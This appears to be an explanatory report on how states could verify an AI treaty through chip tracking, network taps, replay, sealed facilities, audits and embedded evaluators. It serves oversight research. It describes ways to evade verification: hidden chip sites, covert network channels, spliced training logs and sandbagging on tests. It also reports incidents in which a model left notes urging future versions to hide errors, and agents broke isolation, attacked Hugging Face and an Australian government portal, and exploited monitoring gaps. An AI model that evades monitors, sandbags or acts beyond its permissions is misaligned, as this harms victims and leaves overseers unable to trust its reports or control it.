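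Even if splitting the run across sites halved the speed of the 300,000 hidden chips, they would need only 19 days instead of ten. At 5,000 chips a site, the project would need 60 sites, each drawing about 6 megawatts excluding cooling. Satellites would be unlikely to spot them, but more sites would mean more local staff, deliveries and network traffic for informants and intelligence agencies to find.

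Ordinary computers are still far from a practical way to train frontier models. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that the largest decentralised training run is about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. So for now the verifier can ignore these devices and count only specialised chips, such as the H100, which costs about $40,000.

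As algorithms improved, inspectors would have to look for smaller groups of chips. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years about 11,000 H100s could do as much in ten days as 300,000 could at the start. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, fewer than 1,400 would be enough. This smaller group would draw less than 2 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building, so inspectors would probably find it only if the chips' records were complete or someone told them about it.

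## Checking what declared chips were used for

Inspectors who have found and counted a state's chips still don't know what the chips calculated. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into two tasks, showing that the declared work took place as declared and showing that the same machines did no large amount of undeclared work. Suppose a state runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, which gives 24 million chip-hours. If it declares only 20 million chip-hours of work, the verifier can see that 4 million are missing. If it also declares 4 million chip-hours of work that never took place, the total is right, and the verifier can detect the false declaration only by checking the work itself.

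A complete system also has to catch hidden chips and test whether honestly declared work breaks the rules. The system is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would discover 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a state that wanted to cheat would hide a data centre. The state might also combine several small violations that each look harmless, so Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

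### What a use declaration gives away

An ownership declaration mostly reveals where the chips are. A rival could use it to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

A use declaration is far more sensitive than a declaration of the chips themselves. It would include the model weights and training code, which a competitor could use immediately, as well as the training data, the requests people sent to the model and some intermediate results of its calculations. The requests may contain customers' secrets or military plans.

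Total research transparency would solve part of this problem, because the code would already be public. But to repeat a calculation, the verifier would still need the weights, which stay secret under every design. In most of the methods below, the prover therefore keeps the sensitive data and gives the verifier only a fingerprint of it, a measurement, or a short answer.

### Six layers of verification

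Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle detect every kind of violation.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a signed record of its own work | A state may be able to break the chip's security |
| Network taps | Devices record data moving between machines | The fastest connections are very hard to tap |
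| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, for comparison with the declared work | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A state can pick a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

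The last three layers need no new technology, and they can draw on the many people who work on large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. These layers also protect the technical ones, since a state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need help from engineers who might report it.

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and all six were independent, there would be a less than 2% chance that all of them missed it. But a small group of loyal staff could defeat all three personnel layers together, and network taps and analog sensors share a weakness because both need a trusted computer to analyse what they collect. If the six layers amounted to three independent ones, the chance of missing the violation would be 12.5%.

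The layers can also interfere with each other. If chips encrypt their traffic for security, a network tap collects unreadable data unless the owner later hands over the keys inside a secure facility.

### Security features inside the chip

Some AI chips already have two features that a verifier could use. Secure boot lets a chip start only if its system software is an approved version. Confidential Computing hides a program's code and data while the program runs, even from the computer's owner, and produces a signed statement of which program ran.

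Both sides would first read and approve the logging software. Each chip would then start only with that software, record a hash of every model, program and dataset it used, and sign the record with a key that the chip's owner could not read. The verifier would check the signatures and look for missing records. It would learn that a particular model came from particular code and data, but would see only the hashes of all three. The other methods are less direct because they have to infer a chip's work from outside.

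In a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety tests. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current versions of Confidential Computing cannot cover work that runs on several AI chips at once, so they suit small checks better than a frontier training run on thousands of chips. Nvidia has said it will add broader support in a later generation.

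Security is a harder problem than scale. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. A government could put far more effort into an attack and might have the manufacturer's help. China would also have to trust features designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust features designed by Huawei.

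Owners often cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They think new features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, although a treaty could start using existing features much sooner.

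### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. It can work with chips that are already in use, and because it does a simple job, both sides can examine it much more easily than an AI chip. Cankaya describes a check in four steps:

1. The prover declares what its chips are doing.
2. Taps record the traffic on the chosen cables.
3. Each tap calculates a hash of the data, adds the time and a signature, and sends these to the verifier. The prover keeps the data.
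4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.

The prover needs to know that the tap is not sending out the prover's secrets. To check, the prover can split the light in the tap's output cable, read everything the tap sends and recalculate the hashes. The verifier can therefore use a tap that only the verifier trusts.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable between a cluster and the outside world. People outside have to send instructions in and take results out over these cables, and this traffic is small compared with the traffic inside the cluster. They estimate that a data centre serving customers with 200,000 AI chips would exchange about 600 gigabits a second with the outside. Even for 100 times as much traffic,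 the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus data centre.

Taps at the boundary may still miss messages hidden in the timing or addressing of ordinary traffic. Cankaya roughly estimates that countermeasures could reduce this hidden channel to about 100 bits a second, though nobody has confirmed the figure in a real data centre. At that speed, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years. But the channel could still carry about a megabyte a day, enough to send in the code for a forbidden training run if the data is already inside.

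Taps inside the data centre would help to catch such a run. Cankaya estimates that taps on the connections to storage would add 0.3% to 0.5% to the cost of the data centre, and taps on the optical connections between chips would add 0.2% to 1.5%. For a data centre the price of Colossus, both sets together would cost roughly $50 million to $190 million. The taps could record only random samples of the traffic between chips, because there is too much to store. Baker and colleagues put the traffic even at server level at around 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds.

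Short copper cables are a bigger obstacle to tapping the network than cost. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a single rack with copper, which a simple optical splitter cannot tap. Google can connect more than 9,000 of its own chips in a single group, so a tap on the links between groups might miss an entire frontier training run. Tapping copper would need help from the companies that make the networking chips, and Cankaya expects at least a year's work before manufacturing could begin.

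Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger device, a secure processor that sits next to each AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save parts of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Power meters and missing chip-hours

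Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. The verifier estimates how much work the chips could have done and subtracts the declared work. It learns roughly how heavily each machine was used and when, but sees none of the code, data or weights.

The estimate depends on how efficiently the chips ran. Suppose the 10,000 chips from the earlier example are H100s, and the owner declares a single training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 35% of the chips' peak speed, the run would use almost all of the 24 million chip-hours. If the owner secretly reached 50%, it would use fewer than 17 million, and the remaining 7 million could supply 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden training, or 13 times the cap in the MIRI draft treaty.

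A cautious verifier would assume 50% efficiency, but would then suspect an honest company that had managed only 35%. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such companies technical help to run their chips more efficiently. The verifier could also compare a chip's detailed pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared work.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries a check of this kind on an Nvidia H200. It records the electric current during training, inference and work unrelated to AI, and also during training hidden in work declared as inference. Including hidden training makes this the right kind of test, because the main danger is an owner who disguises the work. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power measurements alone would defeat a determined state, but thought the method could work if inspectors could briefly see the code, because the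 inspectors could then record the power use that each kind of work really produces.

### Limits on connections between chips

The parties could wire the chips so that they can hardly train a large model, instead of finding out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still run a model for customers, because the text sent back and forth is little data. Training across many groups would be slow, because the chips would constantly have to exchange large updates to the model.

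Cankaya's figures for customer traffic suggest how well such a limit might work. A group of 128 chips would produce about 190,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At about 4 bytes per token, that is under a megabyte a second, so one full update for a model with 100 billion weights, at 2 bytes per weight, would take three days to send. Companies currently wrap each token in about 250 bytes of formatting, and a limit that allowed for this would let the group send an update in about 70 minutes. Either limit would seriously hinder ordinary training, which exchanges updates thousands of times a day. Developers can compress the updates or send them less often, but the tighter limit leaves a much larger margin against these workarounds.

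Inspectors would check the wiring and then monitor it to make sure nobody added a cable. They would learn how the owner had connected the chips, but nothing about the models, code or customers. Scher and Thiergart judged that this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, but that is an engineering estimate, not a trial result.

The limit does not restrict work inside a single group. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100s would complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. The same chips could also run an existing model to do AI research or to write training data for a new one. So the method works much better for enforcing a cap on very large training runs than for restricting automated research.

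### Replaying a sample of the work

Replay means repeating part of a logged calculation on trusted machines to check whether the results match. During training, the owner regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and gives the verifier a hash of each checkpoint and of the code and data used since the last one. The verifier then picks random segments of training between consecutive checkpoints. The trusted machines rerun each segment from its first checkpoint, and the result is compared with the next checkpoint. For inference, the trusted machines rerun a random selection of customers' requests.

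The verifier must choose the segments only after it has received the hashes. Otherwise the owner could run those segments honestly and invent the rest.

The arithmetic is the same as for checking serial numbers. If a share f of the segments is false, the chance that n random replays find at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table applies this to a state that declares 10²⁶ FLOP of work and uses the false segments to hide something else.

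| Share of false segments | Work they could hide | Chance that 300 replays find one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10²⁴ FLOP | 95% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10²³ FLOP | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10²² FLOP | 3% | 30,000 |

These amounts match the MIRI draft's limits for training a model, modifying one, and training without approval. Three hundred replays would therefore probably expose a forbidden large training run, but not a forbidden modification of an existing model.

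If the log contained 100,000 segments of equal size, 300 replays would repeat 0.3% of the work. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, could do this in about nine days. Detecting false records in 0.1% of segments with 95% confidence would take the same cluster almost three months. Shorter segments would reduce the computation needed, because the chance of detection depends on the number of segments replayed, not their length, but the owner would have to save more checkpoints.

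These figures assume that replay exposes every false segment. If it exposed only half, 300 replays would have a 78% chance of catching a 1% violation. Honest segments can also fail, because computers round their results and chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. If 0.1% of honest segments failed for this reason, 300 replays would have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

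Two recent papers deal with this problem for inference. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates how much a model's answers can legitimately vary, and treats larger differences as suspicious. The method is meant to catch thieves who hide pieces of a model's weights in its answers, and was tested on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how to reproduce a model's output bit for bit, on several types of Nvidia chip, without slowing down the original work. The verifier needs detailed information about how the owner ran the model, but does not need the same type of chip.

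A cheat can hide much less if inspectors can replay a computation exactly than if they have to allow for some statistical variation. Training is harder to repeat than inference because it uses many more chips working together, but Baker and colleagues cite some experiments in which random variation in training was small compared with the signs of cheating.

### Proofs of training

A successful replay shows that the declared steps lead to the declared result, but not that the owner took those steps. The owner could have trained the model another way and then invented a plausible history for it. A proof of training must also rule this out. It consists of the code, the data and the series of checkpoints, together with evidence that nobody could have produced them without doing the training.

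One way to cheat is to join the records of two different runs. Every segment except the join is then genuine, so in a log of 100,000 segments, 300 random replays have only a 0.3% chance of finding the false one. The verifier can instead run a test that needs little compute on every segment, such as checking whether the weights change abruptly.

A developer could also cheat by writing "training" code that copies finished weights from a file disguised as data. Replay would match perfectly because the trusted machines would copy the same weights. To catch this, the verifier has to check that the code calculates each update from the data.

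Baker and colleagues list several further defences. The owner can start from random numbers and train on the data in a random order, neither of which it could have chosen itself. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint shows memorisation of the data the model was just trained on, as a genuine one should. Researchers have some experimental evidence for these defences, but the tests have been limited, and nobody has shown that the defences together exclude every possible forgery.

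These checks also fit older training methods better than newer ones. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, a model produces its own data during training, so nobody can fix a random order for the data in advance. Developers may also have good reasons for unusual code, which makes suspicious code harder to recognise.

As with ordinary replay, the owner can keep the weights, code and data hidden from the verifier if the whole test runs in a secure facility. A zero-knowledge proof would go further by proving mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing anything else about it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) treats such proofs as a fallback for when the technology is more mature.

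### A facility that releases only yes or no

Replays and proofs of training both need a facility that the prover's secrets can enter but only an agreed answer can leave. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of it. The verifier would supply, guard and run the computers, while the prover would control the space around them, block radio signals, search people on their way out and check every outgoing message.

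Suppose the United States wants to check a Chinese training run. China brings the checkpoints, code and data, and both sides confirm that their hashes match the ones recorded during training. The computers replay the chosen segments, run the agreed tests and release one word. The operators then erase the computers' memory while both sides watch.

Both states have to trust the hardware. If China supplied all of it, a hidden feature could make every test come out as "pass". If the United States supplied it, China would worry that the computers were keeping a copy of the weights. China's control over what leaves the facility helps with that worry, but it doesn't help prevent rigged tests.

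The United States also cannot simply replace Chinese chips with its own for these checks. A calculation is easiest to repeat on the same type of chip, but a Chinese chip might contain a feature that recognises the test and falsifies the result. China could instead convert its code to run on American chips, or the computers used for checking could imitate the Chinese chip in software. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitation would take around 10,000 times as much computation, so this method could check only tiny samples.

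Cankaya's system overview suggests a way round this, in which each side would repeat the calculation on hardware it trusts and the two would compare results, still inside a sealed environment. Neither would have to trust the other's chips, and a difference would show that something was wrong, though not who was at fault. The design is at an early stage, and Cankaya's post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* invites critics to look for flaws in it on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

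The verifier could never copy a model with trillions of bits this way, but a single "yes" to a question about methods might confirm a valuable secret. The prover therefore needs to approve the questions, or at least the kinds of question. However, if the prover knows the exact questions in advance, it may be able to prepare a model or log that passes.

A bare "no" is also hard to act on, because either a software fault or a forbidden training run could produce it. Human auditors could investigate, but they would learn secrets and might have to stay isolated afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually investigate instead, since the operators could wipe their memory, but it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough. Until then, the treaty needs rules for who may look further after a failed test and how much they may see.

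### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement states could verify in 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
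| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate calculations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They reached these conclusions under four pessimistic assumptions: developers can split training between distant sites with little loss, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work. The "yes" for data centres therefore does not depend on exempting military computers, which makes it more impressive. Weapons are harder to check because they move around and governments are especially reluctant to let a rival examine them.

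The assumptions are pessimistic about politics and the progress of AI, but much less so about engineering. The plan depends on a neutral data centre that both sides help to build and guard, and on either devices that can fingerprint a data centre's traffic or chip security that withstands a hostile government. Harack and colleagues think teams could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, and complete the whole system within a few years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They describe a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified, but expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

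*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, also covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, any of which could delay installation long after the devices work.

### What exists so far

The first complete trials are small, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two of them. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which makes the trial much more useful than a demonstration by the inventor.

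Even a perfect result on one rack would not show that the equipment works across 100,000 chips, or that it can withstand an intelligence agency that has had months to study it. Manufacturing would also take time. Baker and colleagues think each AI chip might need its own tap or sensor to keep the margin of error small, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

Governments and donors have spent very little on the problem. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for secure devices attached to AI chips, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider range of hardware methods. By Cankaya's estimates, putting taps throughout a single data centre the size of Colossus could cost several times as much as all of that research. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools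 for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

States that want an agreement sooner can accept more intrusive inspections instead. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can enter the building, watch the cables and read some of the code need fewer specialized devices. But they also learn more, so a government that wants to protect its secrets has good reason to fund the devices before it needs them.

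## Checking that disclosed research and safety tests are true and complete

Even when inspectors know what a state's chips computed, they may doubt that its laboratories have disclosed all their methods or that the laboratories' models passed the required safety tests.

A verifier can test a published method fairly easily by training one small model with it and another without it, then measuring how much compute it saves. But nothing in a published method shows whether the laboratory kept a better one to itself. The verifier can compare a declaration of chips with the factories' records, whereas there is no independent record of ideas to compare with the list of disclosed methods.

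### Signs of a withheld method

The most direct check is whether the disclosed methods account for the model's performance. Suppose a laboratory declares that it trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, but a verifier following the published recipe needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same test scores. The disclosure omits something that reduces training compute by a factor of three. If methods improve threefold each year, the laboratory is a year ahead of what it has published.

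Better data and engineering can also save compute, so the gap would only be a reason to ask questions, not proof of a secret algorithm. Repeating the whole training run for this check would also take at least as much compute as the original. The verifier could instead train several small models and extrapolate, but would then miss methods that save compute only in large runs.

A laboratory would pass this check if it kept its best method out of all its declared models. Those models would then not benefit from the method, and the laboratory would need hidden chips to use it at scale, because replaying the calculations logged on declared chips would expose the code. Good chip records therefore limit what a state can do with a secret method during the agreement, but they don't stop it from saving the method to use after it leaves.

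Experiment logs can show where a method came from. Researchers usually try many versions of an idea before one works. If a method appears in the code fully developed, with no record of earlier attempts, someone may have developed it elsewhere, and inspectors can ask to see that work. Code histories also help, because they record who changed what and when. A laboratory could rewrite its history later, but the verifier could detect this if the laboratory had sent it a hash of the whole history every day. Even then, the history would leave out anything researchers did on a separate computer.

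Interviews can reveal work that never entered the records. Suppose 40 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers know about a withheld method. If inspectors choose 60 researchers at random, the chance that at least one of the 60 knows about it is 92%. If each person who knows has a 20% chance of revealing it, the chance of discovery falls to 38%. These figures assume that the inspectors choose whom to interview, since a laboratory that made the choice itself could leave out all 40.

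An auditor who works inside the laboratory has more chances to notice signs of undisclosed work, such as a team that uses a lot of compute but never reports results. Whistleblowers can point inspectors to the right team or computer, but they will do so only if they expect to keep their jobs and stay out of prison.

### How the MIRI draft would check a ban on research

A ban on research is even harder to check, because a state has to convince its rival that nobody is pursuing the banned idea. The code inspections in the MIRI draft would expose a banned method only after someone had used it. To detect the research earlier, the draft relies on monitoring the people who could do it.

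Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because so few people work on frontier AI. Six developers listed 2,708 contributors in all to recent models. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, the draft estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The number critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics of AI.

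Each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the banned topics, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. It would also provide a secure way to report banned discoveries made by accident. The treaty's technical body would run separate checks. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now do something similar, and the body would track where these people work. The two governments would also place auditors in selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

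The interviews alone would not need a large staff. If a team held two interviews a day for 250 days a year, 20 teams could interview each of the 5,000 researchers twice a year. Covering all 70,000 conference attendees as often would take 280 teams, which is still possible, but it would not be possible to cover everyone with basic knowledge.

A bigger problem is that the draft allows the researcher's home state to oversee the interview, to make sure the foreign interviewers behave properly. Few people would reveal a secret government project in front of their own government. The draft's whistleblower rules partly make up for this by forbidding states to punish whistleblowers or their families, stopping confidentiality agreements from blocking reports, and letting anyone report anonymously. Other countries would offer asylum and safe travel. These promises would help an engineer who can get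 abroad with their family much more than one whose government has taken their passport.

Small projects could escape all of these checks, especially if their researchers were students who had never worked at a leading company. If AI systems take over more of the research, there will also be fewer people to interview.

The checks would also restrict the freedom of people who have done nothing wrong. Governments would keep lists of scientists, follow their careers, question them about their work, and punish them for teaching or publishing banned ideas. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent. It makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. But Scher and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen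 bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on it.

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of researchers, but they argue that superintelligence built without an agreement could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is close, or that the ban would prevent it, would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for an uncertain benefit. The safeguards are also weakest where researchers need them most, because a foreign inspector has little reason to object when a government uses the rules against its own critics.

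### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A safety test is easier to verify than a research ban because it is a particular event that leaves records. The verifier must establish that the developer tested the model it uses, that the test took place as described, and that the model did not behave differently because it was being tested.

To check that the model customers use is the one that was tested, Scher and Thiergart propose hashing the model's weights and code during the test. The chips that later run the model for customers would hash them again and sign the result with their secret keys. The verifier could also link the tested model to a declared training run by replaying part of that run.

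Requiring an exact match is often too strict, because developers tend to modify a model between the outside test and its release. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of every change, so the verifier can confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as slight, because a short round of fine-tuning may change few weights but remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

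If the chips cannot produce trustworthy signatures, the verifier could give the public version of the model the same questions and compare the answers. This works only for models that outsiders can use. A state could still run a more capable model in secret, and its rival would have to rely on intelligence gathering to find out. The rival might notice heavy use of such a model in the economy, but Scher and Thiergart warn that its use for AI research or hacking would be much harder to spot, and these are among the uses a rival would fear most.

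In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected signed hashes for this purpose to be ready in one to four years. They thought the problem was mostly solved in principle but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a state.

### Whether the test took place as described

During a test, the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep the questions secret, since a developer who saw them could train the model to give the right answers. Secure computing can protect both. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on an evaluation in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It also describes a confidential biosecurity test whose secure computation took just over a minute, so secrecy doesn't have to make a test slow.

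The verifier also needs to know the conditions of the test, because an accurate score can be misleading. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, someone who can try 60 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The result also depends on which tools the model had and how long it could work. An evaluator can repeat a sample of the tests under the declared conditions to see whether the scores match, but should also try other conditions, including fine-tuning the model for the task.

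### Whether the model behaved differently because of the test

A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or a model might do badly on purpose without anyone intending it to. Researchers call both sandbagging. Matching hashes of the model's weights during testing and use do not rule it out, because the same weights can produce different behaviour when the model recognises a test.

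This is already a practical problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work by Apollo, a safety-testing organisation, and OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

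Evaluators can make tests resemble ordinary work, compare the results with logs of real use, and read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They can also train the model on examples of the task, which may bring out an ability it was holding back. None of these methods guarantees that a model has shown its full abilities, and Scher and Thiergart think this may be impossible to prove for a sufficiently advanced model.

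Even an honest model may behave differently outside a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that results vary more when testers evaluate several AI systems working together instead of a single model.

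Safety tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that designs a working cyberattack in a test can certainly do so, but one that fails might still succeed under other conditions. A treaty that allowed any model to be used once it had failed to design an attack in such a test would treat weak evidence of safety as proof.

### How much assurance an audit gives

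Audits vary greatly in how much they depend on the company's honesty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these differences clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular AI system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety.

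AAL-1 is about the best that current audits achieve, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

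A rival state needs something close to AAL-4 because it fears being deceived. A company's customers can often accept less, since courts, journalists and regulators can help them if the company lies. A foreign government can rely on these much less, and the company's own government may be taking part in the deception.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. For example, a safety finding might lapse when the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. Auditors would combine occasional thorough reviews with automatic monitoring of the things that change fastest.

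Brundage and colleagues also argue that publication cannot replace auditors, because much of the evidence should stay confidential and outsiders need expert help to interpret it. Total research transparency would make more of the evidence public, but it would neither remove the need for experts nor make them independent. The proposal calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and it would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A treaty would also require each government to trust the auditors who inspect the other side, so an auditor chosen and paid by an American company would probably not satisfy the Chinese government.

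### When a sincere declaration is wrong

A developer can also make a false declaration without lying. On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If OpenAI had declared on 19 July that it knew of no attack by its agents, the declaration would have been honest but useless to a verifier.

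The attack was too large for even a busy company to overlook easily. METR's investigation, also published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The second case took longer to discover. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal in June, but the company didn't learn of it until August, so a second-quarter report filed in July would have omitted it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* counts the intrusion among a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face attack. It also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents. No court has ruled on that claim.

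OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps the company did not know about. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine it. Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new flaws, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its safeguards in use, but they had not checked the fixes. A verifier who relied on such a monitoring system would have received incomplete records from a company that believed they were complete.

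A treaty should therefore not treat every false declaration as cheating. Laws such as California's require companies to report serious incidents, but a company can report only what it has noticed. A more useful declaration would also describe how the company searched for incidents and which systems it did not monitor. Companies would have to correct earlier reports promptly and keep their logs long enough to investigate an intrusion discovered months later. Victims should also be able to report directly to the verifier, since Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. The United States and China could send each other corrections through the incident channel they announced in September 2026.

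### Evaluators inside the companies

The incidents led to promises of much closer outside scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent "embedded evaluators" work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They could watch training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and uses its models.

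Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

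OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's announcement give some of the terms. The blogger thezvi collected more terms from the participants' statements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
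| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run, although METR had proposed a broader survey |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; it may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
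| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors get much more access than the public, including to unreleased models, partly trained versions, training data and monitoring records, but less than an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who points out that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

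These limits matter most for completeness, because the approved staff may answer every question truthfully and still not know about a problem elsewhere in the company. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and METR had asked to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. The assessors may therefore learn a lot about certain models but miss other problems they should have looked for.

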